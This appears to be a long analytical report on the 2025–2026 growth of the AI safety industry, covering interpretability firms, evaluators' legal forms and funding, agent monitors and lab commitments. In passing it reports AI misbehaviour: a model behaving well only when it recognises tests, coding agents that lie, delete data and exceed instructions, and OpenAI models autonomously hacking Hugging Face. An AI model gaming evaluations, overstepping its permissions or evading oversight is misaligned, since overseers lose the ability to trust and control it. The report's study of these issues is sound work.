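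They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since few random passages will resemble the ones that activate, say, a neuron for Colorado. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate how strongly a neuron responds to each token. When Tigges and colleagues replaced the real values with the simulated ones, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated functions.

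In the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether these results would hold on strange or hostile text. Interpretability is supposed to warn of behaviour that nobody expected, so success on familiar documents is not enough. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on unfamiliar patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to make it break its rules. It also points out that nobody knows whether the findings apply to the labs' own models, whose designs are secret.

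Goodfire sells tools for reading AI models, so it gains if people believe that models are readable. But its essay and paper cast doubt on sparse autoencoders, which the company had used in its own work since 2024. This is evidence against the idea that a company with investors will publish only what supports its existing methods. Goodfire has also put the retrained image model and an atlas of neurons online, where critics can look for mistakes.

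### A similar turn at Google DeepMind

Goodfire's interest in practical uses may not come only from having investors who expect a return, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had no venture investors, also turned to practical work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that over the previous year the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now works on specific problems whose solutions could help the arrival of very advanced AI go well, and it measures progress with concrete tasks.

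One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, judging its progress by how accurately the autoencoders could reproduce a model's activations with few patterns. Nobody knew what a better score meant in practice. For example, the researchers had predicted that a probe built from these patterns would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not.

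Their example of the new approach is a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because Claude recognised the tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers steered its activations away from this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The test is also an example of the independent check that critics of intentional design want to protect.

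Goodfire had similar scientific reasons for changing course. McGrath likes intentional design partly because it has a clear measure of success, which is whether the tools make training produce the desired result. By early 2026 The Cognitive Revolution was describing Goodfire's shift away from sparse autoencoders and towards the geometry of a model's internal patterns. Two teams with different funding grew dissatisfied with the same method and looked for practical goals, so the change probably didn't require venture capital.

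The comparison cannot fully rule out commercial pressure, because Google sells AI too. Commercial interests may also have influenced which practical problems each team chose. DeepMind's team looked for problems that matter to safety, while Goodfire also worked on materials and medicine.

Practical goals have drawbacks whoever funds the research. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that researchers who choose projects for their expected impact are less likely to make important discoveries, which often come from curiosity. The DeepMind team had already argued that curiosity is valuable as long as researchers regularly check it against a concrete task. By late 2026, Goodfire was publishing more ambitious work than DeepMind on making whole networks understandable, even though Goodfire had investors.

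### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

Goodfire's research also attracted a possible buyer, OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during that period, according to The Information. OpenAI considered buying the startup for more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

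The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that the talks covered a possible partnership as well as a purchase, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire has also worked inside OpenAI as an external assessor.

OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire is strong evidence that interpretability has become commercially valuable, at least to a frontier lab alarmed by its own models. This supports alarm as the explanation for the field's growth at least as well as it supports demand from businesses using agents. A purchase might not have added many researchers to the field, since it would mainly have moved Goodfire's staff to a new employer.

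Ownership by OpenAI could also have made Goodfire's work less widely available. Anthropic owns part of the company, and other labs could use Goodfire's monitors. If OpenAI owned Goodfire, rival labs would have to decide whether to give a competitor access to their models' internals.

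## Nonprofits that became companies, and companies that began as ones

Goodfire has had shareholders since its first year, but some safety organisations relied on donations before selling shares, and others still rely on them. Frontier labs use both nonprofit and for-profit outside testers, so demand for testing alone does not force a nonprofit to become a company. Apollo Research says it converted because demand was outgrowing what a nonprofit could serve. Luthien, a smaller organisation, converted after joining a programme that accepts only for-profits. METR and Transluce remained nonprofits, mainly to protect their independence.

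### Apollo's conversion

Apollo Research started in May 2023 with donors' money. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 that June, and the funder (now Coefficient Giving) later recommended another $2,178,700. According to Apollo Research (2024), its work for the UK's AI Safety Summit showed that a language model could deceive its user under pressure. Apollo was still seeking funding in December 2024, when its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) mentioned "room for funding".

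On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation. It reported "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations, which it thought would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It also argued that safety research had fallen far behind what the risks required, and that a company could grow faster. It expected frontier AI safety to be a large market in the long run and wanted to help shape that market.

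Apollo described demand for its research and evaluations, which it does mostly with frontier labs. The announcement mentioned businesses that use agents only as future customers of a product. It is evidence that labs wanted more testing, but weaker evidence that firms deploying agents were already paying for safety. Apollo had already raised the possibility of converting in 2023, when few businesses used agents, so the spread of agents may have influenced when it converted but cannot have given it the idea.

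Apollo did not have to convert to charge the labs. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the announcement, explains that Apollo generally asked its clients to pay a fair market price. The conversion added the ability to sell shares.

Apollo raised a seed round straight away, led by the venture firm 50Y. It named nine other investors but not the amount. At least three of the nine have an interest in AI safety: Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund (SAIF). Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take, which shows that they believed in its prospects, though some may have cared about the mission as much as the sales forecast. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's governance work and research, so investors' money doesn't account for all of its current staff.

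### Protecting the mission

When a nonprofit transfers its work to a company, the company's shareholders could get for free what donors paid for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit plans to spend its remaining money on work that fits its mission, such as building the field of evaluations, though Apollo had not settled the details as of January.

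Apollo also reserved two seats on the company's board for "mission directors", who must be independent of both the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats in January, and the second mission director will join only if it grows to six. Mission directors will therefore hold a third of the votes at either size, and the other directors can outvote them. They can still ask awkward questions or resign in public, but these powers are much weaker than a veto. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

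Apollo's rules on conflicts of interest date from before the conversion. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result or if the work would misrepresent its research. It accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in one of those organisations take no part in evaluating it. These rules would stop OpenAI from buying a stake in Apollo while Apollo tests its models, but as published they do not stop an investor who owns shares in OpenAI from doing so.

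### Watcher and the new priorities

In January Apollo Research said it was setting up a separate product team, and four weeks later it introduced Watcher, a monitor for coding agents. *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), from Apollo, describes agents that lie to their users, delete data and go far beyond their instructions. An organisation that runs hundreds of agents cannot have a person check every action.

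Watcher checks each agent action against the user's request before it runs, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*. If an engineer asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake on a web page and the agent tries to change the live customer database, Watcher should block the change and give a reason. It also reviews whole sessions for incidents, such as an agent sending data where it shouldn't go.

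Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions. Running it adds 3–5% to the cost of the agent, or $30,000 to $50,000 a year for a firm that spends $1 million a year on agents. These are Apollo's own figures, and customers will find the false alarm rate easier to check than the catch rate. If 100 engineers each have an agent that takes 500 harmless actions a day, a false alarm rate of just under 1% means almost 500 wrongly blocked actions daily, and the engineers will soon complain. They may not hear about the failures that Watcher misses until the damage comes to light.

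Apollo offers a free version of Watcher and one for large organisations. In a later hiring post, Apollo reported that many organisations had deployed Watcher and that more were getting in touch, but it did not say how many pay. This is still the closest thing in Apollo's history to the demand the claim requires, and it became visible only after the conversion.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) compares Watcher to two kinds of software that companies already buy, one for managing employees' devices and one for detecting attacks on them. This seems to fit the advice to enter the market through security. Hobbhahn had warned about safety companies "getting pulled sideways", but Apollo wants Watcher to catch scheming and attempts to escape oversight as well as leaked passwords. Watcher's team is split between research and product, and plans to publish findings that labs can use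 to improve their own monitors.

Apollo had meanwhile made evaluations the second priority of its scheming research, although they were one of the services for which demand had supposedly outgrown the nonprofit. It argued that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do, so it wanted to study how scheming arises and whether longer training makes it worse. This reasoning may well be right, but an organisation that simply followed its customers would probably not have demoted the work they were asking for. Evaluations regained ground in the autumn, when Apollo said it was moving from attacking labs' monitors from outside to mainly evaluating from within.

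Those attacks involved a new kind of conflict of interest, because Apollo was testing the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents while selling Watcher, a monitor that works with both. If Apollo reports that a lab's built-in safeguard is weak, Watcher looks more useful. Apollo has been helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found, which suggests it isn't exploiting the conflict, but a nonprofit with nothing to sell would not have had one.

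Apollo Research is growing. In May it had three people in a new San Francisco office, wanted at least ten there by the end of the year, and was about to open an office in Washington. In a 2026 job advertisement, Apollo put its total staff at about 35. McAleese had counted 19 technical FTEs in September 2025, but the later figure includes all staff, so Apollo probably grew by less than the difference. It was recruiting for research and policy as well as for Watcher, and stated in its later post that applicants did not need a formal background in AI safety. Product engineers hired on those terms are more likely to be new to the field than the senior researchers who left Apollo for Goodfire.

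### Luthien and its accelerator

Luthien, which makes tools for controlling AI agents, planned a product before it became a company. It was already promising "production-ready" tools when it took part in an earlier incubator, according to *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations*.

Luthien gave several reasons for converting to a PBC in early 2026. It had joined the second batch of Seldon Lab, an accelerator (a short programme that gives young companies money and advice), and Seldon required a for-profit structure. Grants arrived too slowly to keep up with the market, and the US tax authorities had not yet told Luthien whether donations to it would be tax-deductible. The use of coding agents was also growing quickly, and Luthien wanted to release products as soon as possible.

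Only Seldon's rule required Luthien to become a company. Seldon is an accelerator, so it invests in return for a stake, which a nonprofit can't sell. According to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, Seldon was offering investments of up to $500,000. Luthien could have declined and waited for grants, and its hopes for the market help explain why it didn't. But it named no customer who needed it to be a company. The investor's rule therefore seems to have decided its legal form, while customers mattered mainly as a future prospect.

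Donors partly funded the investor, Seldon Labs, which is also a PBC. In its appeal on Manifund, Seldon disclosed $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund over the previous year. It was raising money for the second batch from Manifund's users, who would receive a claim on future shares in Seldon, with any returns going to their Manifund balances. Some of the pressure on Luthien to become a company therefore came from people who usually fund nonprofits.

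Seldon reported that the teams in its first batch had raised more than $10 million and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. When a reader asked how much of this would have happened anyway, co-founder Esben Kran claimed credit for at least $565,000 of direct investment, less than 6% of the total. He also said Seldon had helped the companies reincorporate as public benefit corporations and had kept out an investor who might have wrecked one company's mission. Kran has a stake in these estimates, but the $565,000 is modest enough to be believable. Seldon listed drift away from safety-critical problems among the most likely ways its second batch could fail.

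Luthien's protections against mission drift were less advanced than Apollo's. Its charter allows an outside "mission guardian" body to elect a director, but Luthien had put off the appointment with no deadline. Both founders signed pledges to the mission, and their shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the shares. This strongly protects the mission from investors who want to change it, but not from the founders themselves. By April, Seldon Lab had announced that Luthien would pitch at the accelerator's demo day.

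### Two companies that sell tests

Irregular and Alice began as companies. They sell testing to some of the same labs that work with Apollo and METR, which shows that a tester can enter this market without first building a reputation as a nonprofit.

Irregular tests AI models on a platform that simulates cyberattacks. OpenAI cited its evaluations in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind researchers used the platform for a paper on AI's abilities in cyberattacks. Irregular also publishes research, including a paper with the think tank RAND on how to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft.

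Irregular reported "millions in annual revenue" when it announced its $80 million in funding. If that means $2 million to $10 million, the funding equaled 8 to 40 years of revenue. At the rough cost of $550,000 per employee used earlier for Goodfire, that revenue would pay for 4 to 18 people. Irregular had customers, but investors were funding much more growth than revenue from those customers could have supported.

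Alice sells to AI labs and to businesses that use their models. Before a lab releases a model, Alice's researchers attack it with malicious prompts and simulated agent tasks, as Dina describes. After the release, businesses use Alice's service to add their own rules to the lab's safeguards and to run simulated attacks that look for data leaks and breaches of those rules. This second service is much closer to the prediction about agents. Alice does not appear to have published its revenue, so it is unclear which service earns more.

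Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, declined to tell Bloomberg which models the company had tested because the work was confidential. Confidential tests can still make a model safer, but outsiders can't check whether the lab acted on the results.

### Evaluators that stayed nonprofit

METR does similar work for similar clients. It has assessed risks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its funding comes from foundation and individual donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* explains that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy and lets it choose the most promising research.

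METR's head, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that hiring was the main limit on METR's work, and that fundraising was part of the reason because the labs' pay was rising so fast. At that time METR accepted donations from some lab employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations from employees of frontier labs, a source of money it gave up while Apollo was opening itself to investors. The labs still give METR a significant amount of free model access.

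Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, has looser rules. Although it said at its launch that AI companies could not be the main judges of their own safety because of their commercial interests, its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from AI developers, including for evaluations, if it discloses this. Transluce also tells donors that their support lets it make long-term bets. It had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, and its current work inside OpenAI is unpaid apart from computing and facilities, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

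In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Under METR's current rule, Transluce would have had to forgo that 38%. To manage the conflict of interest, Transluce discloses such funding when it publishes evaluations and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. It owns no shares in AI developers.

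FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, charges for its services, with discounts for nonprofits and public bodies. *We are committed to transparency* explains that FAR.AI charges to avoid subsidizing private companies. This is a serious objection to METR's approach, because a donor who pays for a test that a lab could easily afford has less left for work that has no buyer.

| Organisation | Legal form | Payment from AI developers |
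|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Refuses money, accepts free model access |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Allowed if disclosed, but no paid evaluations by November 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Charges for its services |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit, then PBC | Generally asked for a market price before converting |

Refusing payment does not remove every influence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay evaluators, while staff move between all three. He asks whether anyone would trust an oil company's inspectors if they had similar ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing groups too close to the labs. One of METR's lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in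 is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises a set of rules for evaluators drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations. Bak-Coleman argues that the rules cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope affects nonprofits as much as companies. A company that offends a lab loses a client, and a nonprofit such as METR would lose access to the models it exists to study. But the company might also have to lay off staff, which gives it another reason to avoid offending the lab.

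An evaluator's size may matter more to its independence than its legal form. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) called for evaluators inside labs to have no other significant business with those labs, but did not require them to be nonprofits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly asks that evaluators own no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. Anthropic's evaluators include METR and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Losing one lab's fees would barely affect Accenture but would hurt a startup with only three lab customers.

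### Demand, form and stated reasons

Demand from labs doesn't seem to explain why some testers became companies, since METR probably faced the same demand as Apollo and stayed a nonprofit. Nor does offering a product require becoming a company. Transluce offers businesses a tool for analysing agents' behaviour and is still a nonprofit. But a company can more easily raise money to build something before customers pay for it. Apollo and Luthien both converted at that stage, which suggests that expected sales to users of agents affected legal form more than existing sales did.

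Apollo might have been able to rely on grants instead. Coefficient Giving's later $160 million grant to Resolution shows that a research group can become large without investors. But Apollo decided to convert in January 2026, before most of that year's surge in grants, and could not have counted on it. Its announcement does not indicate whether it would have converted if a donor had offered the same money.

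Organisations also choose which reasons to give based on their audience. Apollo was addressing investors and recruits, who like to hear about growing demand, and past donors, who would want reassurance about the mission. Few organisations would announce that they had converted because grants were running short or because the founders wanted shares. There is no evidence that either was true of Apollo, but it would probably have written much the same announcement if it were. METR's reasons need the same caution, since it gives them on pages that ask for donations, and it offers donors independence instead of a financial return.

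Admissions that don't benefit the speaker deserve more weight. Luthien had little to gain from revealing that an accelerator required its new form, and Transluce's disclosure about Anthropic employees makes it easier to criticize. Apollo's claim about demand would be much stronger if it published its revenue from before January 2026, split between labs and businesses that use agents. Even those figures wouldn't account for nonprofits that considered converting and decided against it, since they had no reason to announce anything.

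## Who bought safety work, and when

Frontier labs are the best-documented customers for AI safety work. They were using outside testers by 2023, when few businesses had any agents to protect. Businesses that deploy agents also buy protection for them, but sellers name few of these customers and publish almost nothing about revenue. Investors expected these businesses to buy a great deal, which helps explain the funding rounds. That expectation doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators much deeper access in September 2026, after a summer of accidents.

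### What each explanation predicts

If firms deploying agents created the demand, they should make up most of the customers. Sales should rise as these firms deploy more agents, and the best-selling products should be those that monitor or restrict agents while they run. A bank with 500 agents should spend more than a bank with five, and both should buy without an accident or a new law prompting them.

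Alarm should produce a jump in purchases after an incident, even at firms whose own use of AI hasn't changed. Rules should produce purchases shortly before deadlines, mainly by the firms they cover. If philanthropy mainly drove the field's growth, the earliest investors should be people who care about safety, many of the suppliers should be former grantees, and some of the work should have no paying customer.

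| Explanation | Main buyers | Timing | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deployment | Businesses of all kinds | Follows the spread of agents | Monitoring and protection of agents |
| Alarm | Whoever the incident frightened | Soon after incidents | Whatever might have prevented the last one |
| Rules | Firms that the rules cover | Shortly before deadlines | Audits, tests and reports |
| Philanthropy | Donors, on the public's behalf | Before there is a market | Research and free evaluations |

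The timing of funding rounds is a stricter test of whether alarm or rules drove investment than of whether agent deployment did. Investors in 2024 may have funded a company because they expected businesses to deploy agents in 2026. They could also have expected accidents, but a particular accident cannot explain money raised before it happened.

### The customers that sellers name

The table below lists organisations known to use the work of six startups. Some may not pay for it.

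| Seller | AI developers | Other businesses | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | None named | UK |
| Alice | Anthropic, Google, Cohere | None named | None named |
| Gray Swan | Several, going by its tests in their system cards | Snowflake, also an investor | None named |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Users of its Watcher monitor, not named | UK, for the 2023 AI Safety Summit |
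| Goodfire | OpenAI | "Blue-chip" customers, not named | None named |
| Sequent | None named | Curve | None named |

Only two of the named organisations, Snowflake and Curve, are neither AI developers nor governments, and Snowflake owns part of the company whose product it uses. The list probably understates business customers, because a bank gains little by announcing which product protects its agents and might help an attacker by doing so. Labs, by contrast, name their testers in system cards because an outside test makes a model look more trustworthy. But a startup that had signed a famous bank would usually want to announce it, so the lack of names is some evidence that such contracts were still few or small.

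Published revenue figures are even scarcer. The only one from these six companies is Irregular's "millions", and Irregular's known clients were labs and the British government. Sequoia, which led Irregular's September 2025 funding round, wrote that AI adoption was still early outside large companies and those built around cloud computing, and that the market for securing it "remains nascent". It expected Irregular's work to protect "the enterprises of tomorrow". Investors usually have a reason to make a market sound bigger than it is, so Sequoia's description is fairly strong evidence that most of the demand from businesses had yet to arrive.

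Sequoia's remarks are an investor's impression, not a count of how many firms used agents or what they spent on securing them. Even a count of spending would depend on how it divided the price of products that protect a firm's email and staff laptops as well as its agents. Assigning the full price to agents would exaggerate the market, while counting only products sold for agents alone would miss much of it.

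Records of the labs' purchases go back further. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent evaluations of unreleased models to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. By GPT-5, outside testers were examining whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, escape oversight, plan laboratory experiments or carry out cyberattacks. In its answers to a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the American and British AI safety institutes as testers. The outside groups tested both early versions of o3 and the versions OpenAI was preparing to release.

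Some of those tests concerned agents, since a model that can work alone for hours is useful mainly as an agent. But the model's developer bought the tests, usually to learn what the model could do rather than to check how a particular insurer's agent had recently behaved. Labs commission this kind of testing when they release new models, so demand for it depends on the number of releases, not on how many agents their business customers run.

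The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near a dangerous level of ability or when a developer is trying a new kind of safeguard. It also calls the supply of outside assessors "relatively nascent", so some of the labs' needs may have gone unmet because there were too few assessors to hire.

Governments were smaller customers and sometimes competitors. Irregular's work with the British government and METR's small contract with the European AI Office show that governments will use outside testers. But the US government does much of its own testing. In May 2026 it reached agreements for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to examine new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release*. Ho, the Goodfire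 founder, had warned that governments might do audits themselves. A lab that gets a government test has less reason to pay a startup for a similar one.

### Everything tripled

In the funding totals given earlier, money for companies that protect agents and other AI applications grew at about the same rate as money for the rest of the field. If agents were the main cause of growth, it should have grown faster. The six companies that mainly sell AI security raised about $55 million in 2025 and $183 million in 2026, which is 3.3 times as much. The other startups went from $130 million to $402 million, or 3.1 times as much. Philanthropic funding was on course to grow by a factor of 3.3.

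Three kinds of funding with different purposes grew at about the same rate, partly by luck. Zenity's $125 million round accounts for more than two-thirds of the security companies' 2026 money, and without it their total would have barely risen. Even so, the similar growth suggests that a common cause contributed, such as the speed at which AI models were improving. Better models make agents more useful to businesses, which attracts investors. They also worry donors and raise the value of the companies that develop them, which gives some donors more money to give.

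Sequoia's reasoning combined two of these effects, as the improvement in agents made them both easier to sell and more frightening. The firm liked how rapidly agents improved during 2025, but the demonstration that impressed its partners showed an agent getting past a computer's security software by itself.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July–August 2024 | Lakera, Haize Labs and Goodfire raise $39.5M in total |
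| September 2025 | Irregular raises $80M |
| January–February 2026 | Apollo becomes a company, and Goodfire raises $150M |
| February–March 2026 | AI developers give METR access to their best internal models |
| April 2026 | Anthropic launches Mythos, which worries officials |
| May 2026 | The US government agrees to test three more developers' models |
| June 2, 2026 | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government review |
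| July 21, 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Zenity and Alice raise $265M in total |
| September 12, 2026 | OpenAI's Sam Altman promises to admit outside evaluators, after a similar pledge by Anthropic |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| November 16, 2026 | OpenAI announces its first four embedded assessors |
| December 3, 2026 | The Accord's signatories agree dates |
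| December 31, 2026 | External auditors due |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum internal standards due |

The rounds of summer 2024 came before businesses had deployed agents widely, so agent deployment explains them only if investors anticipated it. But these rounds are only 5% of the $810 million in the funding table, so they are a weak objection to the claim.

The conversions of early 2026 fit the claim a little better. Apollo was about to release a monitor for businesses, although the demand it cited was for work it did mostly with labs. Investors had by then seen a year of fast improvement in agents, and Goodfire raised its $150 million while confidence was high. These organisations were preparing for business customers, but neither Apollo's announcement nor Goodfire's shows that such customers already provided most of their income.

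### Money that came before the accidents

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face reported a break-in. About a week later OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in while it was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* took its headline from OpenAI's description of the event. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own that summer.

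By July 21, startups had raised $473 million, or 58% of the total in the funding table, and the summer's incidents cannot have caused any of that. The remaining $337 million came in August or later, but a large round usually takes months to arrange, so Zenity's and Alice's investors may well have decided before the news broke. If they had, the incidents could account for at most the $72 million that &Truth and Sequent raised in October and November, or 9% of the total.

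Earlier alarm about AI is harder to rule out as a reason for buying safety work. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had worried officials in Washington and Brussels since April. On June 1, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. The next day, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers can submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. He had abolished a mandatory review on his first day back in office, 17 months earlier.

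This concern can't explain the money that startups raised before April, including all of Goodfire's. It could have encouraged the investors who backed Gray Swan in May and Zenity and Alice in August. Those three rounds came to $305 million, more than half of the year's total. They are also the rounds that agent deployment explains best, since all three companies sell protection to businesses. The dates don't show whether investors were thinking about the growing number of agents or how dangerous they were becoming.

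Government rules had not created much business for startups by this point either. The May agreements and the June order both concerned testing by the government. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the law firm Skadden's guide to the June order, notes that the Biden White House had already obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers in 2023 to test their models' safety and security. Those commitments may have encouraged labs to use outside testers, but they date from July of that year, four months after GPT-4 came out, so OpenAI had started using outside testers before it made the commitment.

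A startup also needs to know what a rule requires before it can sell a product that satisfies it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 to review a framework for evaluating models, then declined to publish it. The companies at the meeting knew what the government wanted, but a new testing company would have had to guess or find a client who could tell it.

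### What the labs changed after July

The incidents more plausibly explain what the labs did in the autumn. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made his September promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the industry and drawn public attention to catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that Altman was responding to a pledge by Anthropic, so competition between the labs may also have mattered. Once Anthropic had offered to let outsiders in, a refusal by OpenAI would have looked bad, particularly after its models had broken into another company.

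OpenAI may also have known about the danger before it acted. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack. If so, the lab already had internal reasons to want more checks but promised them only because of a public failure.

However, the incidents expanded a practice that already existed months before the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. The developers also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public one. It also drew on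 another recent exercise in which a tester had worked inside a developer.

Apollo's work with OpenAI also began earlier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the November arrangement as a continuation of joint projects, including one that tested whether OpenAI's training against scheming worked. On July 9, less than two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Apollo published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, which Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists among its work for system cards. The attack involved that model and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't released, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026).

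OpenAI was already using an outside tester for one of the models that got out of control. It then arranged for assessors to examine models earlier in development. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced arrangements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the assessments focus on models during training and while OpenAI's own staff use them. Tests just before release would do little about a model that causes trouble during development.

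The spread of agents among ordinary businesses does not easily explain that focus. A retailer that rents an agent from OpenAI cares whether the agent will delete its orders, but has no obvious reason to request an investigation of whether training rewarded an unreleased model for working against its developer. The retailer might benefit from that work, because bad behavior learned in training can carry over into the product, but nobody has reported that such customers requested it.

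The claim is defensible if labs count as firms that deploy agents, and they do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and OpenAI was running them in its own tests. Labs probably use agents more heavily than almost any other business, and the more work they hand to agents, the more they need to know whether the agents are trustworthy. On this reading, agent deployment did create demand for what OpenAI arranged in November.

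But this demand differs from the kind investors described. They were betting on thousands of businesses, most of which would never train a model. If the important customers turn out to be half a dozen labs, safety startups will have a few powerful clients that can also do much of the work themselves.

The choice of assessors fits the philanthropic explanation better than the commercial one. Of the four assessors, METR and Transluce are nonprofits, Apollo was one until January, and only Goodfire was funded by investors from the start. METR also refuses labs' money, and Transluce is working unpaid during its six-week pilot. Donors had spent years supporting people who could do this work before a frightened lab wanted them at short notice.

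Philanthropy doesn't explain the early investment well, since general venture firms led most of the funding rounds from the beginning. Donors seem to have funded many of the testers that labs used, while ordinary investors paid for most of the business products.

### An auditor by December 31

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's preferred term for AI, is the first promise to the US government that would require several labs to have outside auditors at the same time. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

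1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers.

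The Accord is voluntary. Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it, and Trump called it "morally binding". It originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on December 3. They agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal team by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by that January date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

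This order of events weakens the case that the deadline led to OpenAI's November agreements. OpenAI announced them more than two weeks before anyone set a date, and Altman had made his promise more than two weeks before the Accord. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the pilot as part of keeping its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord may have made it harder for OpenAI to delay or back out. But if OpenAI was finding Altman's promise hard to keep, it also had a reason to cite the later, looser Accord instead.

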